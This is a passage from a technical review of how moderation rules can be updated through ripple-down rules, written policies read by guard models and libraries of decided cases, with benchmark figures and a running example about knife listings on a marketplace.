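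Experts can also cancel a conclusion without replacing it, by adding an exception that has no conclusion. They can then put a new, broader rule at the top of the tree. The expert has to decide whether a correction should be a narrow exception or a broad rule, which Zhou and colleagues' software tried to work out from the user's words. According to Preston and colleagues, a wrong choice does little harm. If a correction is too narrow, a similar case that it does not cover soon comes up, and the expert adds a broader rule then.

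### Evidence from pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use, PEIRS, commented on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, a doctor training as a pathologist built up about 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the system went live and the rest afterwards. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked its comments. The rules were still in use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS, which ended the project.

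Members of the PEIRS group then helped found a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell software of this kind to laboratories. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) gives usage data from one laboratory. Over 29 months, its pathologists added some 16,000 rules while the software interpreted about 6 million cases. Adding a rule took 77 seconds on average, so the total was around 340 hours, or 12 hours a month. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports.

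More rules did not always mean fewer edits. In one sub-domain, pathologists edited 1% of reports from a knowledge base of about 1,000 rules and 5% from one of about 9,300. The larger one may have been built to give more detailed comments, or its pathologists may have been harder to please. The edit rate can't show which, because it measures only whether the pathologist agreed with the comment, so a wrongly accepted comment counts as correct. The paper's authors also had a financial interest in the software.

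*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* covers just over two years, which is too short to show whether rules get harder to add as a system ages. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined this using several years of the company's activity logs. Experts kept adding rules for years, and could still add them very quickly however large or old the knowledge base was. In one example from the book appendix, a knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. This is the best evidence that the method solves the old maintenance problem, although all of it comes from the company's own customers.

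The appendix also cites company figures of over 800 knowledge bases at more than 90 sites. According to the appendix, laboratories send out over 80% of patient-specific reports without a person validating them. Pathologists can't correct reports they never see, so a low edit rate is little evidence of whether those reports are correct.

Pathology also suits the method unusually well because laboratory results are mostly numbers with known normal ranges, and pathologists already read reports as part of their job. By contrast, the policy lead sees only a tiny share of listings, and much of what matters about a listing is in its text.

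### Correcting the errors of another system

The experts in these laboratories wrote all the rules themselves, but the marketplace already has a model that handles most listings correctly. *Paul Compton's home page* describes how ripple-down rules can be wrapped around an existing system, which can be anything that processes cases, including a machine-learned model. The existing system's answer is the default, and a rule overrides it where an expert has found an error. In the knife example, the base model's verdict would replace Rule 0.

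Duplicate invoices can lead a company to pay twice for the same goods, but general methods for finding duplicate records raised so many false alarms that clerks were discouraged from using them. In *An Incremental Knowledge Acquisition Method for Improving Duplicate Invoices Detection*, Vayssiere, Compton and colleagues (2009) built a prototype that wrapped duplicate-detection software in rules, which could take into account what the company had ordered and its history with the vendor. On real invoices that auditors had already checked for duplicates, the prototype reduced the false positive rate from 92% to 18.66%. The researchers called these results preliminary, and fewer false alarms are an improvement only if the rules don't also hide real duplicates.

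Compton also lists a 2023 application to credit risk, in which an expert corrected a machine-learned model trained on 500 loans, with too few examples of some kinds of loan. A machine-learned model has no rules with stored cases behind them, so the researchers stored every training loan that the model had classified correctly. The expert kept adding conditions to a rule until it changed none of the model's answers for the stored loans.

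The expert wrote 11 rules, at about four minutes each. On 10,000 later loans, the rules raised the estimated profit by 10.3%, about half the gain from training on 5,000 loans instead of 500. However, the number of good loans approved rose by 9.1% and the number of bad ones by 8.7%, so the rules mostly added loans of about the same quality as those the model already approved. The researchers also used the model trained on 5,000 loans to choose which errors the expert should look at, and a team that is short of data would not have such a model.

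Experts' rules can outperform a learned model when the cases change. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. The book appendix reports that all four did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data, but that the rules did much better on addresses from all over India. It suggests that the experts knew what an address should look like, while the learning methods had picked up regional statistics.

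### Rules drafted by a language model

In these systems, experts had to choose each condition themselves. In *RuleChef* (July 2026), a language model instead drafts the rules from labeled examples and experts' remarks. The main test was finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, a step in anonymizing them. The rules were text patterns, such as one or two digits followed by the name of a month. Once the patterns are ready, the software runs without the language model and takes 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1.5 seconds for asking a model directly.

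Rules that the language model wrote in a single round of prompting reached an F1 score of 74.2 for items with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 7.4 for items defined by their meaning, such as people and organizations. When the model revised the rules based on their mistakes, the first score fell to 63.2 and the second rose to 38.2. The scores reached 83.5 and 44.4 only when RuleChef also checked each revision on held-out examples.

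Testing still missed a bad rule that a person could spot, a pattern for quantities that also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The pattern had looked perfect on the held-out examples because it matched only two items there, both correctly. The researchers wrote one sentence telling the language model that such numbers are never quantities, and one sentence about each of two other rules. A 92-second repair round then raised F1 for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6, and for the other two types by 3.4 and 0.6 points.

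F1 for demographic details, which none of the three remarks addressed, fell by 2.7 points. This may be chance, since scores varied by about 3 points between runs. But RuleChef does allow such losses, because its language model can rewrite or delete existing rules and its test measures only overall scores. The ripple-down rules method only adds exceptions, and each new exception must not change the results for the relevant stored cases.

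*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, October 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, calls this kind of drafting "Model as Author". In its version, a checker runs each draft on cases that the language model has not seen, and a person decides whether to adopt it. In each of five runs, a model turned a policy sentence about expense claims into a rule that passed six hidden cases, and in three of those runs it succeeded at the first attempt. Clear error messages helped. The model repaired 5 of 10 faulty drafts at the first request when the checker reported only that it "expected ';'", and all 10 when the message explained the fix.

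Tests can miss cases that nobody thought to include, so the expert should also understand the rule. A rule like "category is cookware" is easy to understand, but RuleChef's patterns are strings of symbols that few policy staff could read, so the policy lead would in practice have to judge them by their results.

### What a rule can test

All these rules depend on facts that software can check. Rule 3 needs a field that records whether a blade has one edge or two, but a typical listing has only a title, a category and a description. Experts can add ripple-down rules without an engineer, but Preston and colleagues note that someone first has to design the data the rules use and an interface for it. Their program could do almost nothing with text except test whether two strings were equal.

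Once a field exists, experts can refine how rules use it. A pathologist might define a "high" hormone level as anything above 6 and later find that a rule gives the wrong comment for a borderline patient at 6.5. The pathologist can then add an exception that uses the actual number, without changing the definition of "high" that other rules rely on.

Text patterns can partly substitute for fields. In a second test of RuleChef, on customers' questions to a bank, the rules covered 62.5% of the questions. Their answers were usually right (97.6% precision), but a bank would need a model for the remaining questions. Asking a language model directly gave 98% precision and covered every question.

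A language model can also fill in the missing fields, which Handschuh and colleagues call "Model as Sensor". For each listing, the model would report whether the blade is double-edged and quote the words that show it, such as "sharpened on both sides". Software checks that the quote occurs in the listing, and a rule then determines whether the fact is accepted, since the override rules use only accepted facts.

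Handschuh and colleagues tested this on 376 documents from 100 agreements. A model working alone at a low-effort setting was asked for six complete lists, such as every agreement with a certain property, and got none exactly right. When rules compiled the answers from facts the model had extracted, all ten test questions were answered correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so extraction is cheaper only if the same facts are used for about 36 questions or more. With a small open model, the requirement to quote caused correct values to be rejected, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

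If the model misreads a listing, the policy lead should correct the reading. If the lead instead added an exception to Rule 3 for a knife the model wrongly called double-edged, the next misread knife would need another exception. Checking quotes can't catch a seller who lies about the blade.

A rule can replace a one-word verdict more easily than a longer text. The checker outputs "allow" or "block", so a rule can swap one for the other. If a chatbot gives a subtly wrong explanation, a rule can block the reply or substitute a standard text, but it can't rewrite one misleading sentence. One way around this is to have the model choose among approved passages, or write a sentence with a gap that software fills with a fact. Handschuh and colleagues cite a hackathon project that generated emergency alerts. When software supplied the official hazard term and checked the facts, 99% of 120 alerts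 contained the term and all the facts word for word, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely.

The catalogue also separates two kinds of override. In "Fail-Safe Union", the model and the rules each give a verdict, and the strictest one applies. This suits combat knives, because a rule can block a listing that the model would have allowed. But it could never have released the chef's knife, because no rule can loosen the model's verdict. For that, the rules must be able to overrule the model in both directions, as in Compton's wrapper. In the catalogue's closest pattern, a model proposes an action and rules admit or refuse it. That pattern has so far had only one demonstration run, and no measurement isolates its effect.

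### How exceptions accumulate

In their pure form, ripple-down rules never change or disappear, so every correction makes the tree larger. Some of the new rules duplicate existing ones. In the knife example, a listing titled "medieval dagger" does not contain the word "knife", so Rule 1 does not apply and the default allows the listing. The policy lead has to write a new rule for it, even though Rule 3 already blocks double-edged blades in another part of the tree.

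Richards shows how quickly rules accumulate when each case can have only one answer. In one example, the tree needs five rules to name five animals. If the expert later also wants to know whether each animal is a mammal or an amphibian, each of those rules needs an exception, which makes ten rules. The version that allows several conclusions per case needs eight. The order in which the cases arrive also matters. If the expert had seen a toad before a leopard, one fewer rule would have been enough.

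Software can find some structural faults in a set of rules, such as a rule that no case could ever reach. Handschuh and colleagues planted such faults in sets of rules, and fixed checks found all of them. When language models reviewed the rules instead, they found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten sets of 64 rules each.

Deleting rules is also risky. RuleChef removes a rule if doing so does not lower the overall score on its held-out examples, and in one experiment an automated audit helped cut 36 rules to 9 with little loss. But if the held-out listings include no dagger disguised as cookware, removing Rule 3 would not lower the score, so the rule would be deleted. A team that prunes its rules this way should first add each rule's stored case to the held-out examples.

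## Written policies the model reads at run time

Unlike an override rule, a policy text can use ordinary concepts that software can't check directly. The marketplace's policy lead can write "allow knives for preparing food" without anyone first adding a field that records what a knife is for. But the lead depends on a language model to interpret the sentence, and the model may apply a different standard for which knives are acceptable.

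### How a policy text produces a verdict

Until recently, a platform that changed a moderation policy usually had to change its training data too. In the usual process, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes it, policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a model on the labels. When the guidelines change, the old labels no longer match them, and relabeling everything is often impractical.

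The newer method, which Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt, puts a policy into effect without anyone having to label examples. The model receives the policy text with each listing and returns a verdict, often with a rationale. When the policy lead saves a new version, the checker applies it to the next listing, so a badly worded sentence also takes effect immediately. Listings that were already blocked stay blocked until someone runs them through the checker again.

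A general-purpose model can do this work, but some developers have built smaller models for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes out several steps of reasoning about the policy and then classifies the item. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that outputs only a 0 or 1, in less than 200 milliseconds on a data-center chip. If CoPE blocked a chef's knife, the policy lead would have to guess which sentence in the policy was responsible. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the lead could read the model's reasoning, although a written rationale doesn't prove what caused the verdict.

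### Wording the knife decision

Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote all their policies in the same format: a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. In that format, the knife policy might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| **Definition** | A knife is a hand-held tool or weapon with a cutting blade. |
| **Block** | Any listing that offers a knife, including combat knives, daggers, pocket knives and machetes. |
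| **Exceptions** | Allow a knife if the title or description presents it as a tool for preparing food. The category alone is not enough. Block a dagger even if the seller calls it a kitchen knife. Allow accessories sold without a knife, such as knife blocks. |
| **Borderline examples** | "Curved grapefruit knife, two serrated edges": allow. "Dagger-style knife, double-edged, 25 cm," listed as cookware: block. |

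To write the decision out this way, the policy lead has to rule on pocket knives and machetes too, which this version still blocks. The written policy also covers the grapefruit knife, which an override rule on double-edged blades would have removed.

The exception refers to how the listing presents the knife, not to what the seller intends. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided criteria that require readers to guess an author's intentions or check whether a claim is true, because readers reach different verdicts on such questions. They wanted policies explicit enough that people applying them separately would nearly always agree.

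To find ambiguous wording, the team had a language model paraphrase each policy. A labeling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same texts. The team read the texts that received different labels and clarified the original policy wherever its wording had caused the difference. They repeated this until agreement between the two sets of labels, measured by F1, was above 0.9.

A policy lead could use the same procedure without an engineer if the checker can run two versions side by side. Suppose the original policy allows a knife that is "a tool for preparing food", and the rewritten one allows knives "marketed for use in the kitchen". The two versions might give different results for a blunt ornamental cleaver for a kitchen wall, and the lead would see that the policy needs to cover ornaments. The procedure can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, because nobody reads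 the texts on which their results match.

### Training a model to follow unfamiliar policies

A model trained on a single standard for hate speech can learn what hate speech usually looks like and ignore the policy in its prompt. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies that contradict one another. For each of seven areas, such as harassment and drug sales, they wrote one moderate policy and four others ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five small variations of each policy, for example by removing one protected group, which produced about 15 to 25 policies for each of those areas.

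The same post then appeared in the training data several times, labeled "violates" under one policy and "does not violate" under another. The model could not predict the label from the post alone, so it had to use the policy text. Chakrabarti and colleagues judged each policy only by whether it gave a clear answer, not by whether it was wise.

They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on these data and tested it on posts and policy variations kept out of training. The table compares its F1 scores with those of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that received the same policies.

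| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity toward others in a conversation | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o's low score for harassment comes from caution. Everything it flagged did violate the policy, but it found only 17% of the violations.

These results show that a small model can apply an unseen variation of a policy, but not that it can apply a policy on a new subject. The held-out policies came from the same seven areas, none of which covers knives, and used the format the model had trained on. The GPT-4-based tool had also produced most of the labels, and people corrected the disputed ones. CoPE has so far been tested only in English, and the marketplace would have to test it on its own listings before relying on it.

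### Whether the verdict follows the edit

A model can score well on a policy without reading it closely, because most policies forbid similar things. To test whether the policy's wording determines the model's verdict, researchers have to change the wording and keep the item being judged the same.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took items that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, answered "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that its developers had fine-tuned to apply user-written policies, answered "safe" in only 36%, so in almost two-thirds of cases it still flagged items that no remaining rule prohibited.

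Some of the 64% may not be a response to the deletion. Even with the full policy, Qwen3-4B's F1 score was only 26.9%, and a model that misses many violations will have called some of these items safe before the deletion. DynaGuard's result is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues conclude that its specialized training had weakened its ability to follow a policy, but one guard model is little evidence for a general rule. The test did not include CoPE, whose training was meant to prevent this failure.

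The policy lead's edits usually delete something from the policy. Allowing kitchen knives, for example, means removing part of a ban, and a guard model that behaves like DynaGuard might keep enforcing the old ban. Reasoning seems to help, but it is slow. In Li and colleagues' main tests, Qwen3-4B took about a quarter of a second per item without reasoning and more than eight seconds with it.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with 28 policies to make 2,000 test cases. For example, a medical policy might permit nudity in an anatomy lesson, while a family policy blocks it. To work out the right verdicts, three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a medical setting, and code applied each policy's rules to those facts.

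Accuracy alone can hide a model's failure to follow the policy. A model that blocks the anatomy lesson under both policies is right half the time. Song and colleagues therefore also scored pairs of cases with the same image and opposite correct verdicts, and gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the policy scores zero on these pairs, and one that guesses at random on each case scores about 25%.

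| Model | Accuracy | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B (guard model) | 51.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 51.4% | 1.6% |

Three of the five models did worse on pairs than coin flips would, which means they tended to give an image the same verdict whatever the policy said. People who judged a sample of the cases were right about 89% of the time, so the policies were usually clear enough for people to apply. Newer models may do better, and text may be easier than images.

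*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines what kinds of edits a model can follow. Its 2-billion-parameter guard model checks the actions of AI agents against written policies. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and edited the policies. They wrote 30 cases whose correct verdict changed with the edit and 30 controls whose correct verdict stayed the same.

The model gives two outputs, "compliant or violation" and "safe or unsafe", which failed in different ways. The compliance output was right both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 affected cases and in all the controls. The safety output was right in all the affected cases but in only 24 controls. After the researchers cut the data storage limit from 90 days to 30, the compliance output was still "compliant" for all six newly forbidden actions. The safety output was correctly "unsafe" for those six, but it was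 also "unsafe" for six 14-day storage periods that the new rule allowed.

The model had more trouble when an edit introduced a new distinction. Hu and colleagues split one category into narrower ones and tested the model on 24 actions. It classified 20 correctly, but the four it got wrong were the only ones that required the new distinction. One was reading a file of passwords, which should have moved from "credential access" to the new category "password file access". The model classified it as a harmless workspace action. Dividing "knives" into kitchen knives and combat knives is the same kind of edit, so the policy lead should check the affected listings separately. An average over all listings would hide errors on them because it would include thousands of unaffected listings, such as garden chairs.

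An edit can also affect only part of a system. In Jev-Guard, the policies that operators edit determine the model's diagnosis of an action, but a separate step uses different text to decide whether the action may go ahead. An operator who tightens a rule will see the diagnosis change without any change in what the agent does.

### What each added rule costs

Each exception and example makes a policy text longer, and a model has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it applies each of 100 rules correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it applies all of them correctly to one listing is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

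0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The checker blocks a listing if the model flags it under any rule, so a harmless listing gets through only if the model clears it on every one. In this example, 63% of harmless listings would be blocked. The real share should be much lower, because a model is unlikely to flag a garden chair under the rules on medicines. Even so, an error rate that is tolerable for one rule may block too many harmless listings when there are a hundred rules.

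The chance that a model follows every instruction in a policy can be close to the product of its chances of following each one. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o received ten writing instructions at once. It followed each instruction 85% of the time and all ten 21% of the time, close to the 20% expected if the instructions were independent. When a language model graded the answers instead of a program, it marked 66% of them as following all ten. A team that uses a model to check compliance with a long policy could overestimate compliance in the same way.

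In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under as many as 160 rules. The rules were ones a program could check, such as a word limit, a required first word, or words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
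| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

This decline is steeper than multiplication alone would produce, so the model also seems to become less reliable on each rule as rules are added. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results would imply that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules but only 96.5% of the time with 40. Kutomanov objects that we can't tell from experiments like this how much of the decline is due to the model, because all the rules constrain the same text. For example, an essay with a word limit becomes harder to write with every word it has to include.

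Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for example by splitting it into several steps, because better formatting is unlikely to help. That number may not apply to the marketplace. An essay has to satisfy every rule at once, while a listing for a chef's knife involves only a few of the marketplace's rules, and the checker judges the listing rather than writing it.

Kutomanov designed a task in which the rules don't interfere with one another. The model receives a meaningless string of words and a list of replacements, such as "lake" with "stone", and has to copy the string with every replacement made. A program checks each replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only about half as many.

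Kutomanov measures the effect of each kind of load in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Once a text is longer than roughly 270 words, each doubling of its length lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement near the start of the answer by 1.60. To convert this into percentages, take a replacement that the model gets right 99% of the time:

- The odds are 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, and the log-odds are ln 99 ≈ 4.60.
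- After one doubling, the log-odds are 4.60 − 1.60 = 3.00.
- The odds are then e³ ≈ 20, and the chance of success is 20 / 21 ≈ 95%.

The same loss in log-odds lowers the success rate much more for a less reliable replacement. If the model starts with an 80% chance of success, its log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.21, and its chance of success falls to about 45%. If policies behave similarly, a longer text will reduce the model's reliability far more on difficult rules than on easy ones. The exact numbers come from one old model on a task that requires no judgment, so the policy lead can't use them to work out how many rules a marketplace policy can hold.

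### Sensitivity to wording

Palla and colleagues' main technical objection is that rewording a policy or changing its layout can change the model's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. They tested this on requests for playlists, written by users of a music platform. Moderators had sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". GPT-4o mini then sorted them using several versions of the same policy, which differed in punctuation, length and layout.

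A version of the policy with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and a wordy one the least. Two other versions, one with changed punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, scored 78.90% and 78.97% overall but led to different verdicts on some of the same requests. A policy lead who tidied up the punctuation and looked only at the average would not notice that the checker now blocked some sellers' listings that it used to allow.

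One response is to structure the policy clearly, like the knife policy above. This fits Palla and colleagues' result, but Eliav found no layout that worked best for all five models in the essay task. Four models showed no consistent difference between plain text and text with headings and bullets, and Qwen 35B usually did better with plain text. Moving the same rules from the standing instructions to the user's message improved Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points at 160 rules and reduced Gemini Flash's by 8.7. The marketplace therefore has to test which layout and placement work for its own model, and may have to test again when the provider replaces that model.

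A well-structured policy can still be long, so some systems send the model only the rules that seem relevant. Jev-Guard arranges its policies in a tree with 73 end points. The model chooses a branch at each level, such as privacy or cybersecurity, until it reaches the rules for one kind of check, then judges the action by those rules.

In a comparison on 128 cases, routing each case through a tree to the relevant rules was 3.5 times as fast as putting all 73 sets of rules into one prompt, but less accurate. On the 86 cases with a known safety verdict, the model was right 66.3% of the time with routing and 79.1% with the full prompt. It called 27 of 50 unsafe cases safe with routing and 11 with the full prompt. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy just reaches zero. Accuracy with routing was only 67.4% even when the researchers supplied the correct branch,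 so choosing the wrong branch doesn't explain the result.

Routing has another weakness when a marketplace item falls under two sets of rules. Jev-Guard selects one endpoint per request, so checking a chef's knife with an ivory handle against both the knife rules and the wildlife rules would take separate requests. If nobody made the second request, the model would never read the rule on ivory.

Model developers can also train on varied policies, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did. Li and colleagues never showed their model, LPG, the same list of rules twice in training, so that it could not rely on a rule's position or memorize its wording. LPG also has to give the number of any rule it finds broken, so the policy lead knows which sentence to look at. But on a test with shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG was right 72.2% of the time, barely more than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

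Song and colleagues got a larger improvement by training on pairs. For each image, they took one policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and added this term to the training objective:

loss = max(0, m − [s(block | blocking policy) − s(block | allowing policy)])

Here, s is the model's score for the verdict "block", and m is the margin by which the two scores should differ. If the margin is 1 and the model scores "block" at 2.0 under the first policy and 1.8 under the second, the loss is 0.8. The loss falls to zero only when the scores differ by at least one point, so a model whose score depends only on the image can't avoid the penalty. The larger of the two models, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, got both verdicts right in 72.1% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for its base model. Training on the same data without this term lowered its average F1 from 76.9% to 59.2%.

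The improvement only partly carried over to new policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 86.3% accurate on policies it had trained on and 69.9% accurate on new ones. Gemini 3 Flash, without any special training, reached 78.3% on the same new policies, although PolicyShiftGuard-7B still did better on pairs. A policy lead who expects frequent changes might therefore be better off with a strong general-purpose model than a specialized one.

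### Policy writers and prompt writers

Palla and colleagues also argue that policy-as-prompt requires two kinds of expertise that few people have together. Policy staff now need to understand how a model responds to wording. Engineers who adjust a prompt to improve its accuracy are in effect rewriting the policy, often without training in policy or law. Suppose an engineer at the marketplace finds that the checker makes fewer mistakes on a test when "presents it as a tool for preparing food" becomes "is listed as cookware". The new wording would also allow the dagger in the cookware category back on sale.

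Palla and colleagues recommend regular joint working sessions and shared documentation in the short term, and expect that organizations may eventually employ "AI policy translators" who know both fields. Chakrabarti and colleagues are more optimistic about leaving the work to policy staff. They argue that models like CoPE turn moderation from a machine-learning problem into a writing problem, and that far more people in the field can write a policy than can train a model. But they needed several rounds of rewriting and checking to make each policy clear enough.

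The two teams disagree more deeply about what this clarity does to a policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues think it may be valuable that their method requires explicit criteria, because policy staff can no longer assume everyone shares their judgment. Palla and colleagues worry that staff will start choosing rules because a model can apply them. The policy lead might replace "described as a weapon" with "double-edged", since models handle the second more consistently, even though it lets single-edged combat knives through. Palla and colleagues suggest collecting difficult real cases, such as satire or references that only make sense in one region, to find where a policy's either-or wording fails.

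## Libraries of decided cases

A case library lets the policy lead decide individual listings instead of putting a boundary into words, as a written policy requires. Software compares each new listing with the decided ones and uses the labels of the most similar cases to determine the verdict. In ripple-down rules, by contrast, the stored cases only help an expert avoid mistakes when adding a rule.

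### How a vote among precedents works

The software compares listings by meaning using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system of this kind called CaseLaw. They work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and tested the system mainly on its posts. A model called NoteCap fills in a fixed form for each post, with its main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression, such as a complaint, and a few quoted passages that may matter for moderation. The embedding model encodes this form because raw posts contain much irrelevant text and summaries can omit the words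 that break a rule. In a test on 2,000 posts, precision for safe posts was 85.6% with these forms, 73.0% with summaries and 66.0% with raw text.

Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap once, on 100,000 annotated posts, and leave it unchanged when the policy changes. An expert changes the system's behavior by adding, relabeling or removing cases. Each case has a label, a written reason and its own similarity threshold. CaseLaw retrieves the k cases most similar to a new post and decides as follows:

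- V = the retrieved cases i for which sᵢ ≥ τᵢ
- n(ℓ) = the number of cases in V with the label ℓ
- verdict = the label ℓ with the largest n(ℓ)

sᵢ is the similarity between the post and case i, and τᵢ is that case's threshold. Each case in V counts as one vote, however similar it is. If two labels tie, the system chooses the one whose cases have the higher average similarity. If no retrieved case reaches its threshold, the system refers the post to a person.

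Suppose the marketplace built its library when it still blocked all knives. A seller lists a paring knife with a 9 cm blade, and the software retrieves five cases.

| Stored case | Similarity | Threshold | Counts? | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef's knife | 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes | Block | **Allow** |
| Bread knife | 0.88 | 0.80 | Yes | Block | **Allow** |
| Vegetable peeler | 0.84 | 0.78 | Yes | Allow | Allow |
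| Pocket knife | 0.81 | 0.79 | Yes | Block | Block |
| Dagger sold as a "kitchen knife" | 0.79 | 0.90 | No | Block | Block |

With the old labels, the vote is three to one for "block". The policy lead then relabels the chef's knife and bread knife cases, and the vote becomes three to one for "allow". The embeddings stay the same because the text of the stored cases has not changed.

If the lead had relabeled only the chef's knife, the vote would have been two to two. The cases for "allow" would have had an average similarity of (0.91 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.875, and those for "block" (0.88 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.845. The paring knife would have gone on sale, but a listing slightly more like the pocket knife might have been blocked.

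The dagger has a high threshold because its description sounds harmless. Many ordinary kitchen knives would resemble it, and a lower threshold would make the dagger count against them. Lu and colleagues likewise set higher thresholds for cases where the risk is only implied.

### Precedents that bind and precedents that advise

In CaseLaw the labels determine the verdict. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system from Meta in which a language model decides instead. For each request a user sends to a generative AI product, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters then uses all four examples and their explanations to classify the request.

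Examples added to the library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining usually takes days to weeks. Adding 1,691 examples from two outside datasets raised Class-RAG's score on one of them from 0.229 to 0.791 out of 1, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The added examples came from the same datasets as the test items, so the gain might be smaller for material less similar to the library.

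To see whether the model followed the labels, Chen and colleagues swapped every "safe" and "unsafe" label in the library and removed the explanations. The model's verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe requests, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the base model's safety training. The policy lead's decision to allow chef's knives requires the kind of change that Class-RAG mostly failed to make, from "block" to "allow". A vote depends directly on the labels, although the lead may have to relabel several cases to change the result.

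People also seem to use precedents better when the precedents are binding. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, had 95 people moderate Reddit comments or rate how toxic posts were, using either written guidelines or 15 similar past decisions. Participants given past decisions marked which ones applied, and those decisions determined the verdict. In four of the five groups studied, accuracy was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points higher with past decisions than with guidelines. When language models did the same job, the gain in those groups was 20.8 to 32.9 points.

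Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the precedents. In the same four groups, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines, but verdicts bound by precedent were not significantly more accurate. The comparison between precedents and guidelines somewhat favors precedents, because they came from the same datasets as the answers that counted as correct.

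Systems outside content moderation have mostly used cases as advice. *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication* (2026) retrieves similar past disputes and has a language model summarize how they were decided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a project that collects cases on legal and ethical questions. Experts name the circumstances that matter, and a language model varies those circumstances in the original cases.

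A team can also train a model on its decided cases, as the Chinese video platform Kuaishou does. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "common-law" moderation and says it reduced the rate of user reports by 20%. The model can take in new cases daily, but each update requires training, so a policy lead can't reverse a verdict just by changing a label.

### CaseLaw's test under a revised policy

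Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They used 40,000 posts as the case library, 5,000 to set thresholds and 5,000 for testing, and retrieved 16 cases for each post.

Experts then wrote four exemptions to simulate a change of policy. One covers sadness about a breakup, and another covers factual statements about one person that do not generalize to a whole gender. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, though the posts themselves had not changed. If these posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed a new label.

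The table shows average precision and recall across the four levels, before and after the change. "Fixed examples" means a model that is given retrieved cases with their old labels. Llama Guard is a general-purpose safety model.

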